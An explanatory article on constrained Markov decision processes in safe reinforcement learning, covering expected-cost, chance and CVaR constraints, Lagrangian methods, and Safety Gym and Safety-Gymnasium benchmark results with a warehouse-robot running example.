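# Expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

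## Decisions with a reward, a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty, trying to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost under a stated limit. The cost might be damage to equipment, time spent near a hazard, or the side effects of a drug. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the basic reference for the theory. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who study how to train agents without unacceptable harm, now usually use CMDPs to define what "safe" means.

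### From one signal to two

The ordinary, unconstrained Markov decision process (MDP) goes back to operations research in the 1950s. In an MDP for a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the state might consist of the robot's position, load and battery charge, and the actions are the moves available in that state. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state. For example, a robot that turns left nearly always ends up one aisle over, but occasionally a wheel slips. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number.

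The agent chooses actions according to a policy, π, which may be random, with π(a|s) the probability of taking action a in state s. One run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. For tasks with no natural end, theorists multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest average return. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn by trial and error what works.

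A CMDP adds a second number after every action, the cost, and a cost limit, d. Writing r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, the problem becomes:

maximize the average of r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T, while the episode cost C = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T stays within d.

"Stays within" is vague, and most of what follows is about ways to define it precisely. Policies that meet the limit d are feasible, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest average return. Lowering the cost further below d doesn't in itself make a policy better. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own limit.

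In practice the cost signal is often crude. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. By default, the cost is 1 at any time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or entering a marked danger area, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the episode cost is the number of unsafe steps. The newer benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for collisions, speed, height, forbidden contact and leaving the permitted region, and some of these grow with the size of the violation. Like Safety Gym, it has a reward, a separate cost and a limit that the user can adjust.

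### Why not subtract the cost from the reward?

A designer could combine the two signals and train the agent on r − w·c, where w is a fixed penalty weight. This is easy and common, but Ray and colleagues gave two reasons against it.

First, nobody can work out before training which weight yields which level of safety. A weight of 0.3 trades each unsafe step against 0.3 units of reward, but whether that leads to, say, at most 25 unsafe steps per episode depends on everything else in the task. If the weight is too low, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too high, the agent may not learn the task at all.

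Their other reason is that a fixed weight doesn't ensure safety during training. Even if the designer finds a weight that makes the finished policy safe, the agent still has to learn that policy by trial and error, and its early policies may exceed the limit. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a good deal for a robot that learns among people.

Some numerical evidence on the first point comes from outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero. A bisection search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to find one that met this requirement without overshooting it badly. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried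 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none landed on the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the weight during training, 15 reached the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. The problems are also tiny (the classifier trains in about five seconds). Still, the mechanism is the one Ray and colleagues described, in which the designer chooses an exchange rate and the level follows from that choice.

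Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits help with accountability. Raising a limit from 25 to 40 visibly changes the specification, so someone can object. Lowering a penalty weight has much the same effect but looks like routine adjustment of training settings.

Sometimes no fixed weight will do, however long one searches. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has a two-state example in which only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay there, for nothing, or move right; an agent that is already on the right just stays. The main reward is 1 for moving right and 1 for being there already. A second reward is also 1 for being there already, but −1 for moving, and the policy has to keep its average at 0 or above. (This is a limit on a cost with the sign turned round.) Say the agent starts on the left three times out of four. Then:

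- Always moving brings the second reward to an average of −0.5, which breaks the limit.
- Never moving is allowed, and earns an average main reward of 0.25.
- Moving one time in three brings the second reward to exactly 0 and earns 0.5, the best that any allowed policy can do.

If the two rewards are combined into one, with weight w on the second, moving is worth 1 − w and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if w is below 1 and never moves if w is above 1. At w = 1, all policies are equally good, including those that break the limit. No value of w therefore makes moving one time in three the only optimal policy.

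The example fits a broader result. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a stationary reward, one that depends on the state and action but not on time, cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. This is in some tension with a remark by Ray and colleagues, who support the expressive range of cost functions by citing the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's idea that every goal amounts to maximizing the sum of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis held in its narrow form, designers could fold the cost into the reward and would not need the constraint. The result does not rule out weights that change during training, which most CMDP methods use.

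Ramirez and colleagues grant that a penalty is the better choice when the quantity is a soft preference with no natural threshold, because a hard limit would impose a threshold that the problem doesn't have. Ray and colleagues think that safety requirements generally do have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that d marks this point. This is plausible for motor temperature or noise. It is much less so for injuries, where the twenty-fifth is as bad as the first and the limit is what someone has decided to tolerate.

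Ray and colleagues also claim that constraints, together with training that respects them throughout, solve both problems of fixed weights. The claim holds for the first problem, because d is in the units of the cost and anyone can compare it with what the agent does. Whether it holds for the second depends on the training method. A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues point out, doesn't provide a way to find one without first trying some unacceptable ones. They add that standard methods that keep no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

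### When the cost itself is wrong

A well-known objection to this approach is that it moves the difficulty of specifying the right behavior from the reward function to the cost function. Much of AI safety research starts from the observation that people write reward functions that look right but produce behavior nobody wanted, and they can make the same mistake with cost functions. If the designer of the warehouse robot assigns a cost to collisions with shelves but forgets collisions with people, a policy can meet the limit and still hurt someone.

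Ray and colleagues argue that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgments with the techniques they already use for reward functions. They also conjecture that a separate cost makes the learning easier, because splitting a specification into things to do and things not to do narrows what the learner has to search through. They expect the things not to do to carry over better from task to task. A reward for assembling one kind of product is of little use for assembling another, while "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

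Later work addresses the first half of that reply more than the second. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) presents a method that infers the cost from an evaluator's feedback on the agent's behavior. Its experiments also test whether an inferred cost can be used for a different agent in the same task, which is narrower than the transfer between tasks that Ray and colleagues had in mind. The evaluator was an automated script with access to the true cost, so the experiments test learning from correct feedback and don't show whether people would notice and report the right harms.

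There is also evidence that the form of the cost matters even when everyone agrees on what counts as a violation. *AutoCost* (2023) attributes the failure of existing methods to reach zero violations in Safety Gym largely to the design of the cost function, and uses an automated evolutionary search to find a better one. The costs that worked gave the agent a dense signal and made it aware of its immediate surroundings. A designer may therefore need one cost to state the requirement and a different one to train on, which adds specification work.

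The objection persists. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, distinguishes errors in the objective or safety cost from prediction errors, because a wrong cost can lead to a collision even when the predictions are adequate. It also acknowledges that its framework cannot resolve an underspecified safety objective. On balance, the reply of Ray and colleagues shows that constraints are compatible with attempts to solve the specification problem and gives a decent reason to think they help, but it does not show that they solve it. Even if the cost captures every harm correctly, the word "within" raises a separate difficulty.

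### What "cost at most d" leaves out

The same policy usually produces a different cost in each episode, because the starting state may vary, the transitions are random, and the policy itself may choose actions at random. The episode cost C is therefore a random variable, and the policy determines only its distribution. A limit such as "C is at most 25" can be checked for one finished episode, but a constraint on the policy must also specify which summary of the distribution has to stay within the limit.

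Three summaries are in common use:

- An expected-cost constraint limits the average of C over episodes: E[C] ≤ d.
- A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over: the probability that C exceeds d may be at most δ, a small number that the designer picks.
- A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limits the average of C over the worst fraction β of episodes, for instance the worst 5%.

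Ray and colleagues mention expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints as possible forms of a CMDP. Their Safety Gym supplies the cost at each step and lets users choose how to summarize the costs and what limit to set. In their own experiments they constrain the average cost, as most of the field does. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, assume an expected-cost constraint unless they state otherwise, largely for convenience. Averages keep the problem linear, so well-developed theory applies, whereas a limit on CVaR usually breaks that structure and needs specialized algorithms.

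### The route example

A small example shows how much the summaries can differ. A warehouse robot chooses one route per episode, and the cost limit d is 25.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | 14 | 1,000 with probability 5%, otherwise 0 |

The fast route might cross an aisle where forklifts run, with 1,000 as the cost of a collision. The robot receives the reward of 14 whether or not it collides. This CMDP has one state, two actions and a single decision. A policy is therefore one number p, the probability of taking the fast route, and the episode cost is 1,000 with probability 0.05·p and 0 otherwise.

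In each episode, C is either 0 or 1,000, so no policy can aim to keep every episode's cost just under the limit of 25. How often the robot may take the fast route, if at all, depends on which summary of C has to stay below 25.

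## Limits on the average cost

Under an expected-cost constraint, a single episode may go over the limit by any amount, as long as other episodes stay far enough under it to make up the difference.

### Three ways to add up a cost

The constraint comes in three versions, which differ in how they total the cost of a run:

- Finite horizon: the task ends after step T, and E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d. The route example has this form, with a single step.
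- Discounted: the task has no fixed end, later costs count for less, and E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d.
- Long-run average: the average cost per step, E[c_0 + … + c_T]/T, must be at most d as T grows without end.

The same limit d means different things in discounted and undiscounted constraints. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of an unsafe step today, and one 1,000 steps from now counts as almost nothing. A robot that is unsafe in 25 of every 1,000 steps, evenly spread, has a discounted cost of about 2.5. If a designer wants that level of safety but sets d = 25 in a discounted constraint, the constraint permits about 250 unsafe steps per 1,000.

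Temporary costs do not affect the long-run average. One collision with a cost of 1,000 adds 1,000/T to the average over T steps, and this goes to zero as T grows. A limit on the average cost therefore suits costs that recur, such as energy use, but is poorly suited to preventing a single disaster.

A policy can also meet limits on the average over runs while breaking one of them in every run. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to monitor two regions, R1 and R2. From a third region, R0, it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time in each region. An agent that picks R1 or R2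 at random on its first move and stays there forever also meets both limits, because R1 and R2 each get half of its time when averaged over many runs. In every run, though, one of the two goes unmonitored.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a related problem in processes like this one, where the agent can settle permanently in separate parts. Under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on the frequencies in each run do not cause this problem.

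The two-state example in the previous section has a similar oddity. When three episodes in four start on the left, the best allowed policy moves right one time in three. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows, that fraction depends on where episodes start. If 60% of them start on the left, the best policy moves two times in three, and if half or fewer do, it always moves. The agent on the left faces the same choice each time, but the episodes that start on the right leave it a different amount of room under the limit. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a single policy that is best from every starting point.

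### Counting visits

Average reward and average cost are complicated functions of the policy, which makes the best policy look hard to find at first. Suppose the warehouse robot must pass two doors to reach a parcel, and at each door it either goes through or gives up. If it goes through each door with probability p, it gets the parcel with probability p², which is a quarter when p is one half. In a task with hundreds of steps, these products can have hundreds of factors.

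The solution is to describe a policy by how often it does things. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. In the discounted version,

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. The average discounted reward is then Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a), divided by 1 − γ, and the average cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in x, since twice as many visits to a state-action pair bring twice the reward and twice the cost from that pair.

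Not every table of shares is possible, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For each state s, this gives one linear equation:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′)·P(s | s′,a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations comes from some policy, which one can read off by division: in state s, take action a with probability x(s,a)/Σ_b x(s,b).

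In the two-door example, a robot could toss a coin at the start to decide whether to go through both doors or give up at once. It would reach the second door half the time and always go through it. Dividing the shares gives a memoryless policy under which the robot tosses a coin at the first door and always goes through the second. Under both policies, it gets the parcel half the time. The blog post proves that for every policy, including those that depend on the whole past, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same average reward and cost.

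The CMDP is now a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear limits:

maximize Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a), subject to Σ x(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)·d, the equations above, and x ≥ 0.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) works out which occupancy measures are achievable and uses them to reduce the problem to a linear program. Standard solvers handle such programs efficiently, but they need the transition probabilities, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that the approach is practical only for moderate numbers of states and actions. A robot that navigates by camera has far too many states. In that case the linear program mainly shows what an optimal policy looks like, and a learning algorithm has to find one.

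The method also assumes that all rewards and costs share one discount factor. If a designer discounts battery wear slowly and noise quickly, each needs its own occupancy measure. Eugene Feinberg proved that checking whether any policy meets the limits can then be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm stays fast as such problems grow.

### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

The feasible tables of shares form a shape with flat sides and corners, and at least one corner is optimal. With K cost limits, a corner has at most K more positive entries than there are equations. There is one equation per state, and every state the agent visits needs at least one action, so at most K entries remain for additional actions. An agent with one cost limit therefore needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

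*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that, with K limits on long-run averages, an agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the counterpart for discounted costs, where some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a non-random policy.

The 1989 result assumes that no deterministic policy can split the process into separate parts where the agent could stay forever. The monitoring problem violates this assumption, since an agent that always stays put can end up permanently in R1 or in R2. An optimal memoryless policy for this problem has to randomize in all three regions, although there are only two limits.

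Some designers will not want a randomized policy. The blog post gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes individual decisions hard to explain or answer for. Giving up randomness can greatly reduce the reward and makes the problem much harder to solve. Feinberg showed that even checking whether a deterministic memoryless policy can meet a set of limits is NP-hard.

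His argument turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit every town on a map exactly once, into a CMDP. Towns are states, roads are actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. If a deterministic policy returns home every m steps, its discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ^m). An upper and a lower bound on this reward can force m to equal the number of towns, so any deterministic policy that meets both bounds is a round trip through all of them. A fast method for finding deterministic policies in CMDPs would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

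An agent can avoid random choices more easily by following a schedule. For long-run averages with a single limit, the 1989 paper shows that a fixed rotation among deterministic policies is optimal. The agent must keep track of its place in the rotation.

### Putting a price on cost

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities, so most training methods handle the limit through the Lagrangian. Write R for the return and take any weight λ ≥ 0:

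L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ·(E[C] − d).

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, maximizing L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. Let g(λ) be the maximum, and let P* be the best return of any feasible policy. A feasible policy has E[C] ≤ d, so its L is at least as large as its return, and therefore g(λ) ≥ P* for every such λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound.

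The duality gap is the difference between the lowest dual bound and the optimal value P*, and in many optimization problems it is greater than zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition).

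The proof is based on how the best return changes with the limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for limits of 10 and 40 gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose average cost is at most 25 and whose return is halfway between theirs. The best return at a limit of 25 is therefore at least the midpoint of the best returns at 10 and 40. The same argument works for any pair of limits, so the curve of best return against limit is concave, meaning it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At each point inside its range, a straight line touches the curve from above, and the slope of that line is the best multiplier, λ*.

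λ* can therefore be read as the extra return from raising the limit by one unit, and Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly describe it as a price. Slater's condition keeps d away from the left edge of the curve, where the touching line might be vertical, in which case no finite multiplier would work. The condition always fails when the limit is zero and the cost is never negative. With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero even when the condition fails, by linear programming duality.

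In practice the policy is usually a neural network, which cannot represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy to within ε in every state, and bound the resulting loss in the dual problem by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss could be about as large as one step's maximum reward plus one step's maximum cost weighted by its Lagrange multiplier. They concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so fall outside this class. This restriction matters when the best policy has to randomize. For example, if the policy should choose randomly between two aisles, a Gaussian centered between them puts most of its probability on the shelf in the middle.

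### Why the agent uses up its allowance

With a zero gap, a short calculation shows where the optimal policy ends up. Let π* be an optimal policy with average cost E[C]. Then

P* = g(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = P* + λ*·(d − E[C]) ≥ P*.

The two ends are equal, so everything in between must be equal too, and λ*·(d − E[C]) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either λ* is zero or the average cost is exactly d. If λ* is zero, removing the limit would not raise the best return. So if removing the limit would raise the best return, the optimal policy's average cost is exactly d.

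A direct argument also shows that if some forbidden policy has a higher return than the best feasible policy, the best feasible policy's average cost must equal the limit. Suppose its average cost were 20 under a limit of 25. Mixing in a small share of the forbidden policy would raise the return while keeping the average cost under 25, so the original policy could not have been the best.

The limit d therefore works as a target. A designer who sets d to 25 as an outer bound, assuming the agent will stay well below it most of the time, should expect an average cost of 25 from an agent that optimizes well.

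The calculation also shows that L(π*, λ*) equals g(λ*), so every optimal policy for the constrained problem is among the best policies for the reward r − λ*c. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that a policy can be best for this reward without being optimal for the constrained problem. An ordinary MDP always has a non-random optimal policy, so if the constrained problem requires randomness, some non-random policy must tie with the optimal one at λ*. The two-state example had such a tie at a weight of 1, and in the monitoring problem every policy ties at the best weights.

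The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays at random, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy except random play. Likewise, the right policy in a CMDP is the one that would still do as well if λ were adjusted in response. Many training methods adjust λ in this way, and a later section describes the side effects.

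### The route example with an average limit

The fast route has an average cost of 50, which is 5% of 1,000. A robot that takes it with probability p therefore has an average cost of 50p and an average reward of 10 + 4p. The limit of 25 allows p up to 1/2, and since reward rises with p, the best choice is p = 1/2. The robot then has an average reward of 12 and an average cost of 25, and it crashes in one of every 40 episodes on average.

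Subtracting λ times the cost from each route's reward leaves the slow route at 10 and the fast route at 14 − 50λ. These are equal when the multiplier λ is 4/50 = 0.08.

| λ | Slow route is worth | Fast route is worth | Best choice | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 11.5 | always fast | 12.75 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 10 | any mixture | 12 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | always slow | 12.5 |

The lowest value of g is 12, which is also the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. With a weight below 0.08, the robot always takes the fast route and has twice the permitted cost. With a weight above 0.08, it never takes the fast route and earns 2 units less than the best feasible return. At 0.08, the half-and-half mixture ties with infinitely many others, including always taking the fast route. As in the two-state example, no fixed weight makes the right mixture the only optimal one.

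At a multiplier of 0.08 per unit of cost, a collision counts the same as losing 80 units of reward, which is what the robot gains by taking the fast route instead of the slow one 20 times. Anyone who thinks a forklift collision is worse than that has a reason to change the numbers.

The robot doesn't need a coin toss for any of this. If it simply alternates between the two routes, it has the same averages.

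### Frequent scrapes and rare crashes

Suppose the warehouse has a third route, on which the robot always scrapes along a shelf for 25 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, and earns 12. This route has an average cost of 25 and ties with the mixture that crashes once in 40 episodes. If the route earned 11.9, the optimal policy would never use it and would still crash once in 40 episodes. Many people would see a great difference between always scraping a shelf and occasionally hitting a forklift, but an expected-cost constraint doesn't distinguish them when their average costs are equal.

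Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) make this objection in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* and argue that limiting the average cost leads to riskier behavior during training. Their main concern is how long a violation lasts. Two runs can have similar total costs even if one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other has several stretches of no more than three. Eckel and colleagues regard the long stretch as more harmful and less useful for learning where the unsafe zone begins.

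Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is a proposed metric based on the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, as a share of the episode's length. It takes the highest share in each batch of training data and averages these over batches. To track changes during training, EMCC is computed separately for each third of training, using only the worst batches.

One study compared five training methods on tasks that included steering toward the center of a circular zone, where every step inside the zone had a cost of 1. Episodes lasted 50 steps, the cost limit was 5, and the results are averages over only three training runs per method. On the hardest version, two methods were each unsafe in 11% of all training steps. The average cost did not show that, in the last third of training, the longest violations lasted about a fifth of an episode for one method (an EMCC score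 of 0.20) and half an episode for the other (0.50).

EMCC can also give a low score to a method that exceeds the cost limit. In another version of the task, one method drove straight across the zone, with nine unsafe steps per episode against a limit of five. Because the crossing was short, the method had the lowest EMCC score of all five methods in the last third of training. Eckel and colleagues say that reading the score alongside the cost curve exposes such cases. EMCC also measures how long unsafe behavior lasts but not how much damage it does. In a 1,000-step episode, a one-step collision with a forklift scores 0.001, the same as a one-step brush against a shelf. EMCC is only a way to evaluate training, although Eckel and colleagues suggest building a training objective on it.

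One defence of average limits is that the cost function can record severity. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that a cost can measure damage or simply mark a state as unsafe. If a collision is worse than 1,000 scraped steps, the designer should give it a higher cost. If a collision costs 10,000, the fast route has an average cost of 500, so the robot can take it in only 5% of episodes and crashes, on average, in one episode in 400.

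This reply works when harms are additive. If the designer would accept 1,000 steps of scraping to avoid one collision, and two collisions are exactly twice as bad as one, then the average is the right summary, and treating the two kinds of harm alike matches the designer's preferences. The complaint then applies to benchmarks that assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, not to the constraint.

However, the reply requires the designer to decide before training how many scrapes equal a collision, and to put both costs on the same scale as the limit. This sets a fixed exchange rate between two harms, much like the one between harm and reward that Ray and colleagues wanted constraints to replace. The cost assigned to a crash also determines the permitted crash rate, which in this example is 25 divided by that cost. If the cost is wrong by a factor of ten, the permitted rate is ten times too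 high or too low.

Separate limits avoid some of this. The designer can give every collision a cost of 1, allow an average of 0.001 per episode, and set another limit for scrapes. Nobody then has to weigh collisions against scrapes, and a safety officer could debate the collision limit directly. The robot would take the fast route in 2% of episodes and crash once in 1,000. Paternain and colleagues set a similar limit in a small test, where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. They required the agent to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to use the safe one. Because the unsafe bridge is shorter, the exact optimum would still use it in about 1% of runs.

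Some harms depend on earlier steps, as when a motor may survive eight separate seconds of overheating but not eight in a row. A cost that depends only on the present state and action cannot express this unless the state includes a count of consecutive unsafe steps. The designer can then set the cost to 1 for the first unsafe step in a run, 2 for the second and so on. Eight unsafe steps in a row have a total cost of 36, while runs of three, three and two have a total cost of 15. The problem is still a CMDP and all the theory above applies, but it has more states and the designer has to know how quickly the damage grows.

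Large, rare costs are also hard to learn from, because an agent that has never crashed has no evidence from its own experience that the fast route can incur a cost. Dense cost signals worked best in *AutoCost*, and a cost of 10,000 incurred once in several hundred episodes is a very sparse signal.

The reply fails when the designer cares about the spread of costs itself. A warehouse may be able to absorb a loss of 25 on every run but close permanently after a single loss of 1,000. If closing is the real harm, it should be included in the cost of a collision, which may then be too high to put a sensible number on. Otherwise, the designer can have the state track the total cost so far and charge 1 at the end of any episode whose total exceeds 25. The average of that charge is the probability of exceeding 25, so limiting it gives a chance constraint.

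## Trained agents end up near the cost limit

By complementary slackness, an optimal policy's cost equals the limit whenever the limit lowers its return. Agents that learn by trial and error with neural networks are rarely optimal, so experiments are needed to show whether their costs also end up near the limit. In the study with the most runs per task, agents finished close to the limit on every task, but in a broader benchmark many finished far below it or well above it.

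### Safety Gym's tasks and scores

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves in two dimensions, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks: moving to a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, and pushing a box to a series of positions.

The robots have to avoid hazards (circles on the floor that a robot can drive through), vases (fragile blocks), pillars (fixed obstacles) and gremlins (moving objects). In the button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Each task comes in a version with some of these objects and a version with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe path.

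Ray and colleagues kept the default cost of 1 per unsafe step and set the limit at an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment that differed only in their random numbers. They compared five methods:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard training methods that improve the policy in small steps. Here they ignored the cost.
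- PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian train on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the average cost is above 25 and lowering it when the cost is below 25.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) works out a new penalty weight at each update, with the aim of keeping every new policy within the limit.

The scores at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments, are fractions of what unconstrained PPO scored:

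| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The cost rate is the share of unsafe steps over the whole of training, including the early mistakes. The violation score looks only at the end and counts only the excess over the limit:

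violation = max(0, average cost − 25) / (average cost of PPO − 25).

If unconstrained PPO averages 125 unsafe steps per episode, a score of 0.026 means exceeding the limit by 2.6 steps. Ray and colleagues computed the score for each run before averaging, so runs that finish below the limit do not offset runs that finish above it. The small positive scores of the Lagrangian methods therefore mean that some runs finished above the limit.

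An agent that averages 25 unsafe steps and an agent that never moves both have a violation score of zero. TRPO-Lagrangian had similar violation scores on Point (0.014) and Doggo (0.019), but its return was 0.565 on Point and 0.054 on Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's return on Doggo was 0.0. Agents trained on Doggo without a limit learn to walk well, so the constrained agents failed to learn how to walk safely. The table therefore shows that Lagrangian agents rarely finished far above the limit, but it can't show how many finished far below.

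Ray and colleagues say that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints", but they do not claim that agents settle at the limit. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* describes a procedure that would make agents settle there. In its example of a self-driving car, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine for collisions until the car meets that rate. The procedure does not reward the car for colliding less often than that.

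CPO did much worse on safety than the Lagrangian methods, which surprised Ray and colleagues because earlier work had found the opposite. They attribute CPO's poor result to approximation errors in its updates. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD*, a later benchmark, that CPO has a theoretical bound on its worst violation, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee. In Safety Gym, CPO still exceeded the cost limit by more than half as much as unconstrained PPO did.

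### Average costs after training

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added robots and tasks. In some of the new tasks, simulated walkers earn reward for running fast but incur a cost for breaking a speed limit. The cost limit was again 25, and the results include each trained agent's average cost, which shows how far below the limit it finished.

PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was within 5 of the limit of 25 on nine of the 40 navigation tasks, below 20 on nineteen and above 30 on twelve. In ten of the nineteen low-cost results, the agent barely did the task, with an average cost of 1 or less and at most 13% of unconstrained PPO's return. Six of these ten were Doggo tasks. In one of them, the unconstrained robot earned a return of 42, while the constrained one earned 0.06 and incurred no cost.

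The other nine agents had costs between about 10 and 20, and some could have earned more within the limit. When Car had to reach goal positions, PPO-Lagrangian earned 14.6 at a cost of 9.8, while RCPO, another Lagrangian method, earned 18.5 at a cost of 21.5. The agents were not optimal, so these results don't contradict complementary slackness. Ji and colleagues warn that the success of Lagrangian methods depends heavily on their settings, such as the multiplier's starting value and how fast it changes.

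Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used four navigation tasks for Point and four running tasks. They set two cost limits for each task, did ten runs of 35 million steps for each limit, and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit in all 16 combinations of task and limit. When Point had to reach goals, for example, the cost was 9.1 under a limit of 10 and 25.5 under a limit of 25.

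They also trained agents with a fixed weight on the cost. For each limit, they tried 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 and picked the one that should have brought the cost to the limit. The resulting costs ranged from 2% to 127% of the limit. Adjusting the weight during training therefore brought agents much closer to the limit than choosing it in advance, even though the search for a fixed weight took a lot of compute.

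All eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, and Ji and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on them with a limit of 25. The average costs differ although the method and the limit were the same:

| Task | Ji and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Point, moving in a circle | 23.3 | 19.9 |
| Point, reaching goals | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| Point, pressing buttons | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| Point, pushing a box | 33.2 | 25.4 |
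| One-legged runner | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Two-legged runner | 4.9 | 22.6 |
| Cheetah-like runner | 0.0 | 22.3 |
| Four-legged runner | 5.4 | 27.8 |

Spoor and colleagues used larger networks, started the multiplier at 1 instead of 0.001, and rescaled the rewards and costs so that a given multiplier had the same meaning in every task. They also measured cost over far more experience than Ji and colleagues, who used ten rounds of evaluation. It isn't clear from the two studies which difference mattered most, but the results suggest that PPO-Lagrangian ends near the limit under some settings and not under others. A cost far below the limit doesn't always mean that training went badly. For example, the cheetah-like runner earned a reward of 3,025 at zero cost in the study by Ji and colleagues, and 2,746 at a cost of 22.3 in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

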